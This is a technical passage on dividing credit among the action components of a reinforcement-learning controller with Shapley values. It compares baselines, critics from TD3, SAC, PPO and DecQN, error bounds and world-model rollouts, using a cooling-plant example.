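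The remaining options use random draws and average the payoff over them. Drawing uniformly from all legal settings compares the controller with one that picks settings at random. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) warn that uniform draws can fall so often in irrelevant regions that they hide the behaviour of interest. For example, most random torques would make a walking robot fall over, so almost any sensible torque would look very good by comparison.

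Setting an absent component to a value drawn from logged actions compares the controller's action with its usual behavior. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, uses such draws to train simulated cars to avoid oncoming vehicles and one another. Early in training, two of the cars mostly steered nearly straight. By 100,000 episodes they had learned to bear left, so the default drawn from their logs was also a left turn, and an ordinary left turn no longer stood out from it. On a task with three cars and two obstacles, Huang also tried a default of zero and the mean of 32 logged actions. Both produced worse driving than a single logged action. These results, from three runs per method, show which default works better for training, not which gives the best explanation.

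The mean of several actions is a risky replacement. If a car passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its mean steering angle points at the obstacle. Averaging the payoffs of the two manoeuvres, rather than the steering angles, avoids this problem. If the draws come from a log, a record from a winter night may be a strange comparison for a summer noon. An analyst can restrict the draws to similar states, or draw from the policy itself, which gives actions that the controller might have taken in the same state.

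Averaging over draws also hides differences between them. Merrick and Taly show that the shares for a collection of replacements are the averages of the shares for each replacement. Suppose that the fan and valve are idle throughout the log, while the pump is idle in half of the records and running in the other half. The shares are then the averages of 7, 3, 1 and 10, 0, 1. The pump gets 1.5, although its share is 3 against half of the records and 0 against the other half. Reporting the spread along with the average would reveal this difference.

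Here are the results for the same action under all six comparisons. In the random draws, each component is equally likely to have its idle or its chosen setting. The same is true of the fan and valve in the policy draws, but the pump has its chosen setting two times in three.

| Replacement | Fan | Pump | Valve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Previous settings | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
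| Old controller | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random legal settings | 4.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Logged actions | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 11 |
| The policy itself | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Li, Lee and Bareinboim found a similar dependence when they divided credit among time steps. Their agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. When they compared the agent with random behaviour, nearly every step received similar credit because one wrong move can ruin the plan, though the credit tapered off after the door. They then compared it with a navigator that takes the shortest path and ignores walls. The steps after the door received almost no credit, since the navigator would have taken them too. Most of the credit went to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the navigator would not have made.

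### Draws from the policy and the advantage

When the replacements come from the policy, the total has a familiar meaning. Suppose that a stochastic policy draws each component independently once it has seen the state, so that

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s).$$

The payoff of a coalition is the average action value when its members keep their settings and the policy redraws the others:

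$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q(s,\ a_C,\ a'_{\bar C})\big].$$

With every component present there is nothing to redraw, so $v(N) = Q(s,a)$. With none present the policy redraws the whole action, and the average of $Q$ over the policy's own actions is $V(s)$. Efficiency then gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a).$$

The component attributions therefore divide the advantage among the settings.

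Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, define the same payoff for a team whose members draw their actions independently. They prove that the joint advantage equals the sum of the members' separate advantages when each member's advantage takes account of the actions of those before it. The result holds for any order of the members. *Sequential Multi-Agent Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) gives a proof in three lines, which rests on cancellation. For the order fan, pump, valve, it comes down to

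$$Q - V = \big[v(\{F\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \big[v(\{F,P\}) - v(\{F\})\big] + \big[v(\{F,P,V\}) - v(\{F,P\})\big],$$

where $F$, $P$ and $V$ inside the braces stand for the three components. Every term except the first and last payoffs appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Averaging these sums over all orders gives the Shapley values.

In the last row of the table, $V(s)$ is 14.5 and $Q(s,a)$ is 21, so the advantage is 6.5. In the order fan, pump, valve, the contributions are 4, 2 and 0.5. If the pump comes before the fan, it adds 1 and the fan then adds 5. The averages are 4.5 for the fan and 1.5 for the pump, and the valve adds 0.5 in every order. The pump's contribution is smaller here than with random legal settings because the policy already favours the pump's present setting, so $V(s)$ already includes part of its benefit.

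Researchers who train teams of agents also use policy draws, but they started from difference rewards. A difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that choosing the default can be a problem. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), a well-known training method, avoids the choice. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that COMA compares each agent's action with redraws from that agent's own policy, as Wu and colleagues do for each action coordinate. In the notation above, the result is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the contribution of a player who joins last. For the cooling plant, these contributions are 5, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 7.5 instead of 6.5 because the fan and pump interact.

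Averaging shares of the advantage could mislead an engineer, because in any given state the fan's share averages to zero over the speeds the policy draws. In the example, with the pump at its chosen setting, the fan's share is +4.5 when the fan runs and −4.5 when it idles, and each happens half the time. Its long-run average will therefore be near zero even if the plant can't do without the fan. The typical size of the share, ignoring its sign, is more informative.

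### Deterministic policies

If absent components come from a deterministic policy, each of them gets the setting it already had. Every coalition then has the same payoff,

$$v(C) = Q(s, a) \quad \text{for every } C,$$

so every marginal contribution is zero and so is every attribution. The calculation has compared the action with itself. Some training methods add random noise to a deterministic policy's output so that it tries new actions, and for a noisy action the shares need not be zero. They add up to $Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi(s))$, the gain or loss from the noise.

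Policies that are almost deterministic have nearly the same problem. Engineers often train a stochastic policy and then run it at its mean action, without the random variation. Suppose that near the mean setting $m$ of one component, the action value is

$$Q = c - k(x - m)^2,$$

and that the policy's draws for $x$ have standard deviation $\sigma$. Choosing $m$ instead of a random draw gains $k\sigma^2$ on average, and this is the component's share if it doesn't interact with the others. Halving the random variation cuts the share to a quarter. As training makes the policy more certain of its fan speed, the fan's share shrinks towards zero while the plant needs the fan as much as ever. For a deterministic controller, or one close to it, an analyst needs a replacement from outside the policy, such as idle settings or the old controller's.

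### An experiment with absent agents

In the main experiment on replacement actions, Heuillet and colleagues treated whole agents as players and compared three substitutes for an absent agent: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying an agent still in the coalition.

Heuillet and colleagues' first environment was Predator-Prey, in which three predators chase a faster prey. They trained five sets of agents and estimated each predator's Shapley value by Monte Carlo sampling. They drew 1,000 random coalitions, ran one episode with the predator and one without it for each, and averaged the differences in reward. As a check, they applied the exact formula to all coalitions, with 1,000 episodes per coalition to even out chance. When all predators had the same speed, the two methods' values differed by 5% on average. The predators' Shapley values were unequal despite their equal speeds, and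 matched how often each predator caught the prey.

A second experiment gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, against 1.3 for the prey. The faster predators caught the prey more often and got larger shares. The sampled and exact shares differed by 8% on average for the two faster predators and by 53% for the slowest, whose share was so close to zero that even a small error was a large percentage of it. Both calculations used the same replacement, so these differences measure how well 1,000 samples reproduce the full calculation, not whether the replacement was a good one.

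Most of the evidence on that comes from the second environment, Harvest, where six agents gather apples and a tree stops producing if they strip it bare. When absent agents did nothing, five agents had similar shares and the sixth had almost none. In play, the sixth agent wandered without picking apples. Heuillet and colleagues then removed it from the map, and the team's reward stayed at around 450 while the other shares hardly changed. This is a good check because it removes a player instead of substituting for it.

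The three exclusion methods gave fairly similar comparisons between agents but different share sizes. In Harvest, the shares calculated with an absent agent copying another agent differed by an average of 73.1 reward units from those calculated with it doing nothing, and by 20.5 from those calculated with it acting at random. If an idle team earns nothing, a reward of 450 comes to about 90 for each of the five useful agents, so a gap of 73.1 is very large.

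Heuillet and colleagues explain that moving substitutes bump into borders and kill trees, which lowers the team's reward and therefore the shares. They consider substitutes that do nothing the most faithful method where the environment allows it. The advice is sensible, but the explanation is incomplete. By the efficiency property, exact Shapley shares add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up entirely of substitutes. The full team earns the same whichever method is used, so if random substitutes lower the total of the exact shares, a team of random agents must earn more than an idle team. In Harvest it probably does, because agents moving at random will pick some apples. The lower shares would then partly reflect a higher baseline reward.

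The warning about disruptive substitutes also applies to the components of one controller. A random torque in one knee can topple a robot, and then the settings of its other joints hardly matter. But doing nothing is less often safe for a component than for an agent, because a limp knee can topple the robot too. Copying another component's setting makes sense only for interchangeable components, such as a row of identical fans, since a valve can't use a fan's speed. The sizes of the gaps found for agents don't apply to components, because an excluded agent was absent for a whole episode, whereas component attribution replaces a setting for a single step and the controller can then correct the damage.

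### Combinations that break a rule

Every coalition except the full and empty ones mixes two actions, and the mixture may be illegal even if both actions are legal. For example, the simulated server cabinets of Frontier have three valves whose openings must add up to one. If the controller's action is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the replacement is an equal split, the coalition containing only the first valve gives (0.5, 0.33, 0.33), which adds up to about 1.17. A mixture may also be absent from the critic's training data, which is a problem for any learned payoff.

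Dividing all three openings by 1.17 restores their sum to 1, but it also moves the first valve from 0.5 to 0.43, so the coalition no longer contains the setting whose effect it should measure. Keeping the 0.5 and shrinking the other two to 0.25 each is better. Even then, the last valve to join always adds nothing, because the other two have already fixed its opening. With only two valves, either one fixes the other, so each gets exactly half of the total whatever the plant does, and this division of credit contains no information about the valves. Treating the linked valves as a single player is more honest, and the analyst can then compare whole splits of the flow.

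If the controller's network produces unrestricted scores that a later step converts into valve openings, the scores can be the players instead of the valves. Every mixture of scores is legal, but the shares are then assigned to scores inside the controller rather than to valves. Similarly, if the plant has a safety interlock, such as one that prevents a heater from running without a fan, an analyst can send the mixed command to a simulator and let the interlock correct it. The shares then describe commands, which may differ from what the equipment did.

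Drawing the absent settings only from recorded actions that match the settings still present also avoids illegal mixtures. Merrick and Taly show the drawback with an invented hiring model for a moving company. The model uses only whether an applicant is male, and in the invented data every good lifter is male. For a man who lifts well, matching draws give sex and lifting 0.05 each, although lifting has no effect on the model's output. Drawing the absent inputs without regard to those still present gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. Similarly, a valve that does nothing could get credit because it usually opens when the fan is running.

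Exact matching also fails on continuous settings. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* considers a case where each value in the record being explained appears nowhere else in the data. Fixing any one of them leaves only that record, so whichever input comes first gets credit for the whole difference in output, and all inputs end up with equal shares. A log of fan speeds to four decimal places would have the same problem. Accepting near matches helps, but there is no clear rule for how near they should be.

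### Policies that choose components in sequence

Some policies choose one component at a time and take the earlier choices into account. For a team of agents, *SrSv* (2025) writes such a policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) explains that choosing actions one agent at a time is appealing because each step searches one agent's options instead of all the joint combinations. But the components are then no longer independent, so "draw the absent components from the policy" can mean several things.

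Suppose the cooling controller first sets the fan to its idle or chosen setting with equal probability, then makes the pump match it. It picks the valve's setting independently, again with equal probability. $V(s)$ is now 15.5, so the action with all three at their chosen settings has an advantage of 5.5.

| How the policy fills the absent slots | Fan | Pump | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a whole new action and ignore the settings still present | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
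| Rerun the policy in order, holding the present settings fixed | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Draw only actions that match the present settings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls the corresponding choices for model inputs random, interventional and conditional baselines. All three rows add up to 5.5, because the full action is worth $Q(s,a)$ and a completely redrawn one is worth $V(s)$ on average. The advantage identity therefore holds even when the components are not independent. If they are independent, the three methods also give each component the same share.

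When the policy reruns in order, holding the fan on also turns the pump on, but holding the pump on doesn't change the fan because the policy has already picked the fan's setting. The fan therefore gets all the credit for the pair. Selmonaj and colleagues describe a related variant of the Shapley value that counts only orders in which causes come before effects, which here means the fan before the pump. Combined with rerunning, this variant also gives the fan 5 and the pump 0. Matching draws split the credit equally because the two settings always occur together, so either can be inferred from the other.

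The order in which a controller chooses its settings may have nothing to do with the plant. *PMAT* (2025) treats this order as something to optimise in training. If the cooling controller chose the pump setting first and matched the fan to it, the plant would receive the same actions with the same probabilities, but rerunning the policy would give the pump a share of 4 and the fan a share of 1. Those shares help an engineer find which choice inside the controller led to the result. Drawing whole new actions is better for finding what the settings did to the water, because the shares then depend only on the actions that reach the plant.

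## How the learning algorithm changes the attribution

After choosing the replacement values, an analyst still needs a payoff for every coalition. The true $Q(s,a)$ depends only on the plant and on the policy that acts afterwards, so two algorithms that arrived at the same policy would give the same true shares. In practice, however, the analyst computes the payoffs from the functions learned in training, which vary a lot between algorithms. Some algorithms learn a critic that can score any action, while others learn only $V(s)$.

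### Critics that score any action

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a deterministic policy and two critics, each of which can score any mixture of chosen and replacement settings. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced the method to deal with overestimated action values. Training an actor to maximize a critic's predictions tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated, and the error then carries into later predictions.

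The critics learn from a replay buffer, which stores the controller's past steps. For a stored step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, both critics move towards the same target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,2} Q'_j\big(s',\ \pi'(s') + \epsilon\big).$$

The primes on $Q$ and $\pi$ mark slowly updated copies of the networks, and $\epsilon$ is a small amount of random noise. Taking the lower of the two predictions reduces overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues compared an older method's predictions, averaged over 10,000 states, with the returns of 1,000 actual episodes on two simulated walking robots. The older method clearly overestimated the returns, and taking the minimum greatly reduced the error. But the comparison concerns the policy's own actions, whereas most coalitions contain an action that the policy would never take.

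The critic will return a number for such an action whether or not it was trained on anything similar. The noise in the target trains it only on actions close to the policy's, since the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is never larger than 0.5, on tasks where settings usually run from −1 to 1. In the experiments, the controller also acted at random for the first 1,000 or 10,000 steps out of a million, so the buffer contains some unusual combinations, but mostly from states that an untrained robot reaches. It may not contain any examples of a running robot with one knee suddenly limp. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that each training update reduces the error only on a small batch of data and does not guarantee a reduction elsewhere.

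Some methods for learning from fixed datasets deliberately lower the critic's predicted values for actions unlike those in the data, as *Action-Free Offline-to-Online RL via Discretised State Policies* (Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana, 2026) describes. Suppose that such a critic values the cooling plant's idle and full actions correctly but values each of the six mixtures 2 too low. The shares are still 7, 3 and 1, because the penalty affects the three components equally and leaves the total at 11. However, the apparent interaction between the fan and pump rises from 6 to 8, and that between the fan and valve rises from 0 to 2. If the critic also values the idle action 2 too low, the total rises to 13 and each component is credited with two thirds too much. Real penalties are unlikely to be this even, and uneven ones would favour some components over others.

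### The entropy bonus in SAC

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, also learns a critic for whole actions from a replay buffer, and everything above about unfamiliar combinations applies to it. Its policy is stochastic, so replacement values can come from the policy itself. But its values measure something other than reward alone. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, train the controller to collect reward while acting as randomly as it can afford to, which helps it explore. The measure of randomness is the entropy of the policy in a state,

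$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

and a number $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets how much a unit of entropy is worth in units of reward. The two value functions become

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

$V(s)$ counts the entropy bonus for the current step and $Q(s,a)$ does not, as *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) states outright. The average of $Q$ over the policy's actions is therefore no longer $V(s)$ but $V(s) - \alpha H$. That average is the payoff of the empty coalition when replacements come from the policy, so the shares add up to

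$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = Q(s,a) - V(s) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)).$$

With SAC, the Shapley shares add up to the advantage plus the entropy bonus. In the earlier example with policy draws, $Q$ was 21 and its average over the policy was 14.5, so the shares added up to 6.5. The policy chose between two settings for each component, with an entropy of about 2.02. If the critic had come from SAC with a temperature of 0.5, the entropy bonus would be about 1.01 and $V(s)$ would be about 15.51. An analyst who checked the shares against $Q - V$ would then expect 5.49 instead of 6.5, and might mistake the difference for a bug.

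One could restore the match by adding $-\alpha \log \pi$ to the payoff, so that the shares divide $Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - V(s)$. When the policy draws its components independently, this changes component $i$'s share by

$$-\alpha\big[\log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) + H_i\big],$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of that component's draw. The pump's chosen setting, which the policy picks two times in three, loses about 0.12. Its idle setting would gain about 0.23 merely for being rarer. Few engineers want to credit a pump for being surprising, so it is better to leave the payoff alone and accept the extra term in the sum.

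Published definitions of the soft $Q$ are not always consistent about the first step's bonus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first defines the soft $Q$ with this bonus included, but its update rule leaves it out, as the equations above do. The update rule determines the numbers in a trained critic.

Idle replacements don't remove the entropy completely, because $Q$ still contains the entropy bonuses for all later steps. A fan setting gets some credit for leaving the plant in a state where the controller can vary its actions without losing much reward. By linearity, the share is the sum of a reward part and an entropy part, but the critic learns only their total. To separate them, an analyst can run rollouts and add up the rewards alone, or train a second critic on rewards alone with the policy fixed. The shares can also be on a different scale from the original reward. Haarnoja and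 colleagues drop the temperature from their formulas by dividing the reward by it. If the reward is in dollars and the temperature is 0.5, shares from a critic trained that way are twice as large as they would be in dollars.

### PPO and the missing payoffs

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, usually learns $V(s)$ and no $Q(s,a)$. During training it compares what happened with what $V$ predicted, for instance through

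$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which estimates the advantage of the action that the controller actually took. With replacements from the policy, this is the total that the component shares should add up to. A log of PPO's training therefore contains a noisy estimate of the total for every step but nothing with which to divide it. For the cooling plant, it covers the full and empty coalitions and leaves out the other six.

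A simulator that can return to a saved state can supply the rest cheaply. The analyst applies each coalition's mixture for one step, reads the reward and the next state, and lets the learned $V$ stand in for everything afterwards:

$$v(C) \approx r_C + \gamma V(s'_C).$$

Eight simulated steps are enough when the replacements are idle and the plant responds predictably. $V$ may again be unreliable, because PPO learns it from the states that its policy visits, and a mixture may lead to states outside that set. Running the controller for some steps before using $V$ reduces the dependence on it but takes more computation. Without a simulator, a world model can generate the rollouts.

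The analyst can also fit a $Q$ critic to the finished controller. The controller's logs are often poor data for this, because a finished PPO controller varies each setting only slightly and the critic has to extrapolate to idle. Training may not leave better data, because PPO needs new samples for each update, as Haarnoja and colleagues explain, so nobody has a reason to keep a large store of old and varied actions. Where experiments are safe, the analyst can collect a better dataset by running the controller normally and, at random moments, setting a random subset of components to their replacement values for one step. The critic is then trained on the same mixtures of chosen and replacement values that it will later score.

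PPO avoids SAC's complication. It uses entropy as a training aid rather than as part of the goal, so $V$ normally predicts reward alone.

### Critics built from separate utilities

Decoupled Q-networks, or DecQN, take a different approach. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning*, give each of the $N$ action components a few allowed settings, often just the lowest, zero and the highest. A single network then predicts a utility $U_i(s, a_i)$ for every setting of every component, and the action value is the mean:

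$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i(s, a_i).$$

There is no separate actor. The controller simply picks the setting with the highest utility for each component.

The Shapley values of such a critic need no coalitions at all. Let $b$ be the replacement action. A coalition's payoff is

$$v(C) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{j \in C} U_j(s,a_j) + \sum_{j \notin C} U_j(s,b_j)\Big].$$

When component $i$ joins, only its own term changes, from $U_i(s,b_i)$ to $U_i(s,a_i)$. Its marginal contribution is the same whoever is already present, and so is the average over all orders:

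$$\phi_i = \frac{U_i(s,a_i) - U_i(s,b_i)}{N}.$$

Seyde and colleagues' largest task is a simulated dog with 38 action components. Computing the exact Shapley values would normally require about 275 billion payoffs, but here it requires only 76 utilities. When replacements are drawn at random, the average of $U_i$ over the draws replaces $U_i(s,b_i)$.

Training a DecQN critic fits only the mean of the utilities, so a raw utility can't be read as a component's contribution. Adding 5 to every fan utility and subtracting 5 from every pump utility leaves $Q$ unchanged. It also leaves the shares unchanged, because each share is a difference between two utilities of the same component. The replacement must be one of the allowed settings, so if the critic has only three fan speeds, an old controller's speed of 0.37 can't be used. When the controller follows its critic, $U_i(s,a_i)$ is already the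 highest utility available, so no share can be negative and the shares can't be used to find a harmful component in the controller's preferred action.

Like any additive critic, it also makes every interaction zero. For the fan and pump, with the valve idle, the interaction is

$$\frac{1}{3}\Big[\big(U_f(a)+U_p(a)\big) - \big(U_f(a)+U_p(b)\big) - \big(U_f(b)+U_p(a)\big) + \big(U_f(b)+U_p(b)\big)\Big] = 0,$$

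where $a$ and $b$ stand for the chosen and idle settings, and the valve's utility has already cancelled. Every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. No choice of utilities gives the true interaction of 6.

The shares an additive critic learns depend on its training data. They are correct if all eight combinations have equal weight, but a trained controller mostly takes actions near its preferred one. Suppose the data contain only the full action, with a payoff of 21, and the three actions with one component idle, with payoffs of 11, 15 and 20. The critic fits these four payoffs perfectly, so its shares are the losses from idling each component alone, which are 10, 6 and 1. It therefore predicts a payoff of 4 when all three components are idle, but the actual payoff is 10.

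Seyde and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small two-player game whose payoffs a sum cannot represent. When exploration was entirely random, DecQN learned wrong values. With an exploration rate of one half, it learned accurate values around the best choice and solved the game. In another game, the players earned most when both pushed in the same direction and least when they pushed in opposite directions. DecQN could not reliably solve a one-step version with high penalties, but it solved a 1,000-step version in which the players could see their current velocity and use it to coordinate. On standard robot tasks it performed about as well as two leading actor-critic methods, and Seyde and colleagues conclude that those tasks require coordination through the state rather than within a single action. This explains how a critic without interactions can control a dog with 38 actuators.

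Later work extends the performance results but doesn't settle whether the interactions within one action are zero. In *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024), the controller starts with two settings per component and ends with nine. It matched or beat the same two actor-critic methods on tasks that penalize large actions. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared settings, so an additive critic can represent this part of the immediate reward exactly. On models of human muscles with 39 action components, the critic overestimated values until the researchers enlarged the network.

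In *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026) add settings next to those with high predicted values and remove poor ones. Their controller had the highest average return on four of eight tasks, though they found in their own tests that this selection did not explain the result. Their DecQN baseline did very badly, scoring 172 on a running task where their controller scored 788. This gap is not evidence against additive critics, because both controllers use averaged utilities, and the researchers left DecQN untuned and updated it an eighth as often.

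Tang and colleagues' condition for an additive critic to be right, that the problem splits into parallel parts, is sufficient but strict. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a looser condition, in which each group of action components directly sets its own state variables but the later dynamics and the reward may depend on all of them. The cooling plant meets this condition because the fan sets the air flow, the pump sets the water flow, and neither directly changes the other's. But the heat removed depends on both flows, which is where the 6 comes from, so $Q$ is not a sum even though the direct effects are separate. The paper proves that its method, which improves one group at a time with the others fixed, reaches the best policy if a change that helps by a group's own value function always helps the whole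 action too. That justifies choosing settings separately, but it is much weaker than what an additive attribution needs.

Their practical method combines the separate value functions with a small network. If that network were nonlinear, the combined critic could represent interactions, and the analyst would have to evaluate coalitions again. In their test, which moves a point around a plane, the best version used two linear layers, which amount to a weighted sum. The closed form therefore still applies, with learned weights in place of $1/N$.

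There is also a middle way. DecQN is the simplest member of a family that can include utilities for groups of components. If a critic adds a term $U_{fp}$ for the fan and pump jointly, the fan's share of that term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[U_{fp}(a,a) - U_{fp}(b,a) + U_{fp}(a,b) - U_{fp}(b,b)\big],$$

which needs only four values. For the cooling plant's joint term these are 6, 0, 0 and 0, and the fan gets 3.

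### How payoff errors reach the shares

Suppose that a critic's payoff for every coalition is within $e$ of the truth. Write $\hat v$ for the critic's payoffs and $\hat\phi_i$ for the resulting shares. Each marginal contribution is a difference between two payoffs, so it can be wrong by at most $2e$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights $w(C)$ that add up to one. Therefore

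$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \sum_{C} w(C)\Big[\big|\hat v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{i\})\big| + \big|\hat v(C) - v(C)\big|\Big] \le 2e.$$

The $2e$ bound on the error in each component's share doesn't depend on the number of components. It can't be tightened, because the pump's share is wrong by exactly $2e$ if the critic's estimate is $e$ too high whenever the pump is present and $e$ too low whenever it's absent. The shares can't all be wrong by $2e$ in the same direction, because their total depends only on the full and empty coalitions and so is also off by at most $2e$. A pairwise interaction combines four payoffs, so its error is at most $4e$.

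With $e = 1$ in the cooling plant, the pump's true share lies between 1 and 5 and the valve's between −1 and 3, so the analyst can't tell whether the valve helped. The interaction, estimated at 6, lies between 2 and 10, so it is positive.

An error common to all coalitions does not affect the shares, because it cancels in every difference. The error in each share is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors across coalitions. The critic that overestimated the fan and pump together by 3 made no error on coalitions that did not contain both, so this bound is 3, compared with 6 from the simple bound. The actual error in each share was 1.5. A critic with a large but uniform bias can therefore divide credit more accurately than one whose errors are small on average but vary between coalitions.

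Small differences between settings are the more serious problem. In the runs by Nooranbakht and colleagues, the average predicted values of a component's nine settings typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9%, depending on the task. Suppose six utilities are each about 100 and vary by 1 across settings. No share can then exceed 1/6, or about 0.17, but an error of 0.1 in the payoffs, a thousandth of $Q$, allows an error of 0.2 in a share. The published figures average over many states, and settings may differ more within a single state. Even so, a critic that predicts returns to within a fraction of a percent can be too inaccurate to use for attribution.

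The analyst still needs a value for $e$. The average training error is not a substitute, because it is computed on the actions in the replay buffer and measures how closely the critic matches its own target. Rollouts from a few of the coalitions check the error directly, but the worst error may be in an untested coalition.

### When twin critics disagree

TD3 and most current versions of SAC train two critics, so you can check the attribution by comparing their shares, without extra training. If the two shares for a component differ by $D$, at least one is wrong by $D/2$ or more. Payoff errors of at most $e$ change a share by at most $2e$, so at least one of that critic's payoffs is wrong by $D/4$ or more.

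Comparing both the payoffs and the shares is better than comparing the shares alone. In the table, the first critic has the cooling plant's usual payoffs. The second critic's payoffs differ in two rows of the original list and in the same two rows with the valve on. The table leaves out the valve because it adds 1 to every payoff.

| | Idle | Fan | Pump | Fan and pump | Fan's share | Pump's share |
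|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 10 | 14 | 10 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Second critic | 10 | 14 | 12 | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 10 | 14 | 11 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Lower of the two | 10 | 14 | 10 | 18 | 6 | 2 |

The pump's share is 3 under both critics, but it is made up differently, with an interaction of 6 under the first and 2 under the second. The last row shows the error that results from reusing the training code, which takes the lower prediction. That is sensible for the training target, but here it gives the pump a share of 2, which matches neither critic, because some marginal contributions subtract one critic's payoff from the other's. Averaging the payoffs avoids this problem, since by linearity it gives the average of the two critics' shares.

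Agreement between the two critics is much weaker evidence than disagreement because, as Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge, the critics are not fully independent. They learn from the same replay buffer and, in TD3, towards the same target. If the buffer has no examples of the pump running while the fan is idle, both critics have to extrapolate, and similar networks may do so in similar ways. Critics trained separately on different data would be a stronger check, provided that each learns to evaluate the same fixed policy.

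### Controllers with equal returns

Two controllers can receive the same reward but have different attributions. If a plant has two identical fans and needs only one, one controller may learn to run fan A and another to run fan B. Measured against an idle baseline, each controller's attribution gives all the credit to the fan that controller runs, and both attributions are correct.

The shares can differ even when the controllers take the same action in the same state, because $Q$ includes what they do afterwards. Suppose someone idles the pump for one step. A controller that restarts it a minute later loses almost no return, so the pump's share is small, while one that waits until the water overheats loses a lot, so the pump's share is large. The two controllers earn identical returns if nobody ever idles the pump.

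Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) give experimental evidence of such hidden differences in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi, changing only the random starting point. By checking every state the taxi could reach, they found 82 networks that behaved identically while completing five jobs. Gradient-based rankings of input importance nevertheless differed between these networks. The differences are modest in the rankings that the paper prints, where fuel, for example, comes second or third.

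Those rankings concern observations, and component attribution based on measured return wouldn't depend on a network's internal workings in the same way. A second result from Gross and colleagues is more relevant here. When they required seven jobs instead of five, the chances of success for five of the identical policies ranged from 0 to 1. Replacing an action component can also push a system into states that its controller doesn't normally reach, where policies that had looked identical may recover differently and so have different component shares.

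No published study seems to compare component attributions across learning algorithms. Qian and colleagues came closest, computing the importance of screen features for three algorithms, including PPO, on Ms. Pac-Man. The controller trained with A2C chose the same action throughout, so its importances were close to zero. Each controller also learned its own features, so a feature in one need not match the same-numbered feature in another. Action components, such as pumps, are easier to compare because they are the same for every controller. A fair test would start TD3, SAC and PPO controllers from the same saved simulator state, use the same replacement values, and score each coalition by measured reward without entropy. Comparing each critic's shares with its own controller's measured shares would then separate the critic's errors from real differences between the policies.

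## Computing the payoff with a world model

Many plants have no simulator that can return to a saved state, but a learned world model can be used instead. Like a critic, it can score combinations of settings that the controller never tried. A critic returns one number for the whole future, but a world model also predicts the path, so the same rollouts can supply payoffs in dollars, in degrees or in minutes above a temperature limit.

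### From a recorded state to a payoff

To divide the cooling plant's noon decision among the fan, the pump and the valve, an analyst can proceed as follows.

1. Start the model in the state $s$ recorded at noon.
2. Pick a coalition $C$. Keep its components at the settings the controller chose, and give the other components their replacement values.
3. Feed the state and this mixed action to the model, which predicts a reward and the next state.
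4. Let the controller's policy choose the next action from the predicted state, and carry on like this for $H$ steps.
5. Add up the discounted rewards, with an estimate of the value of the last state for everything that comes later.
6. Repeat the rollout $M$ times with new random draws, and average the results.
7. Do the same for every other coalition, and put the payoffs into the Shapley formula.

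With hats for predictions, the payoff is

$$v(C) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\, \hat r_k^{(m)} + \gamma^H V\big(\hat s_H^{(m)}\big)\Big].$$

The replacement lasts only one step, so the controller can switch an idled pump back on at the next step. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) instead describes rollouts in which the whole sequence of actions is fixed in advance. Fixing the later actions would make the pump's share include damage that the controller would normally repair.

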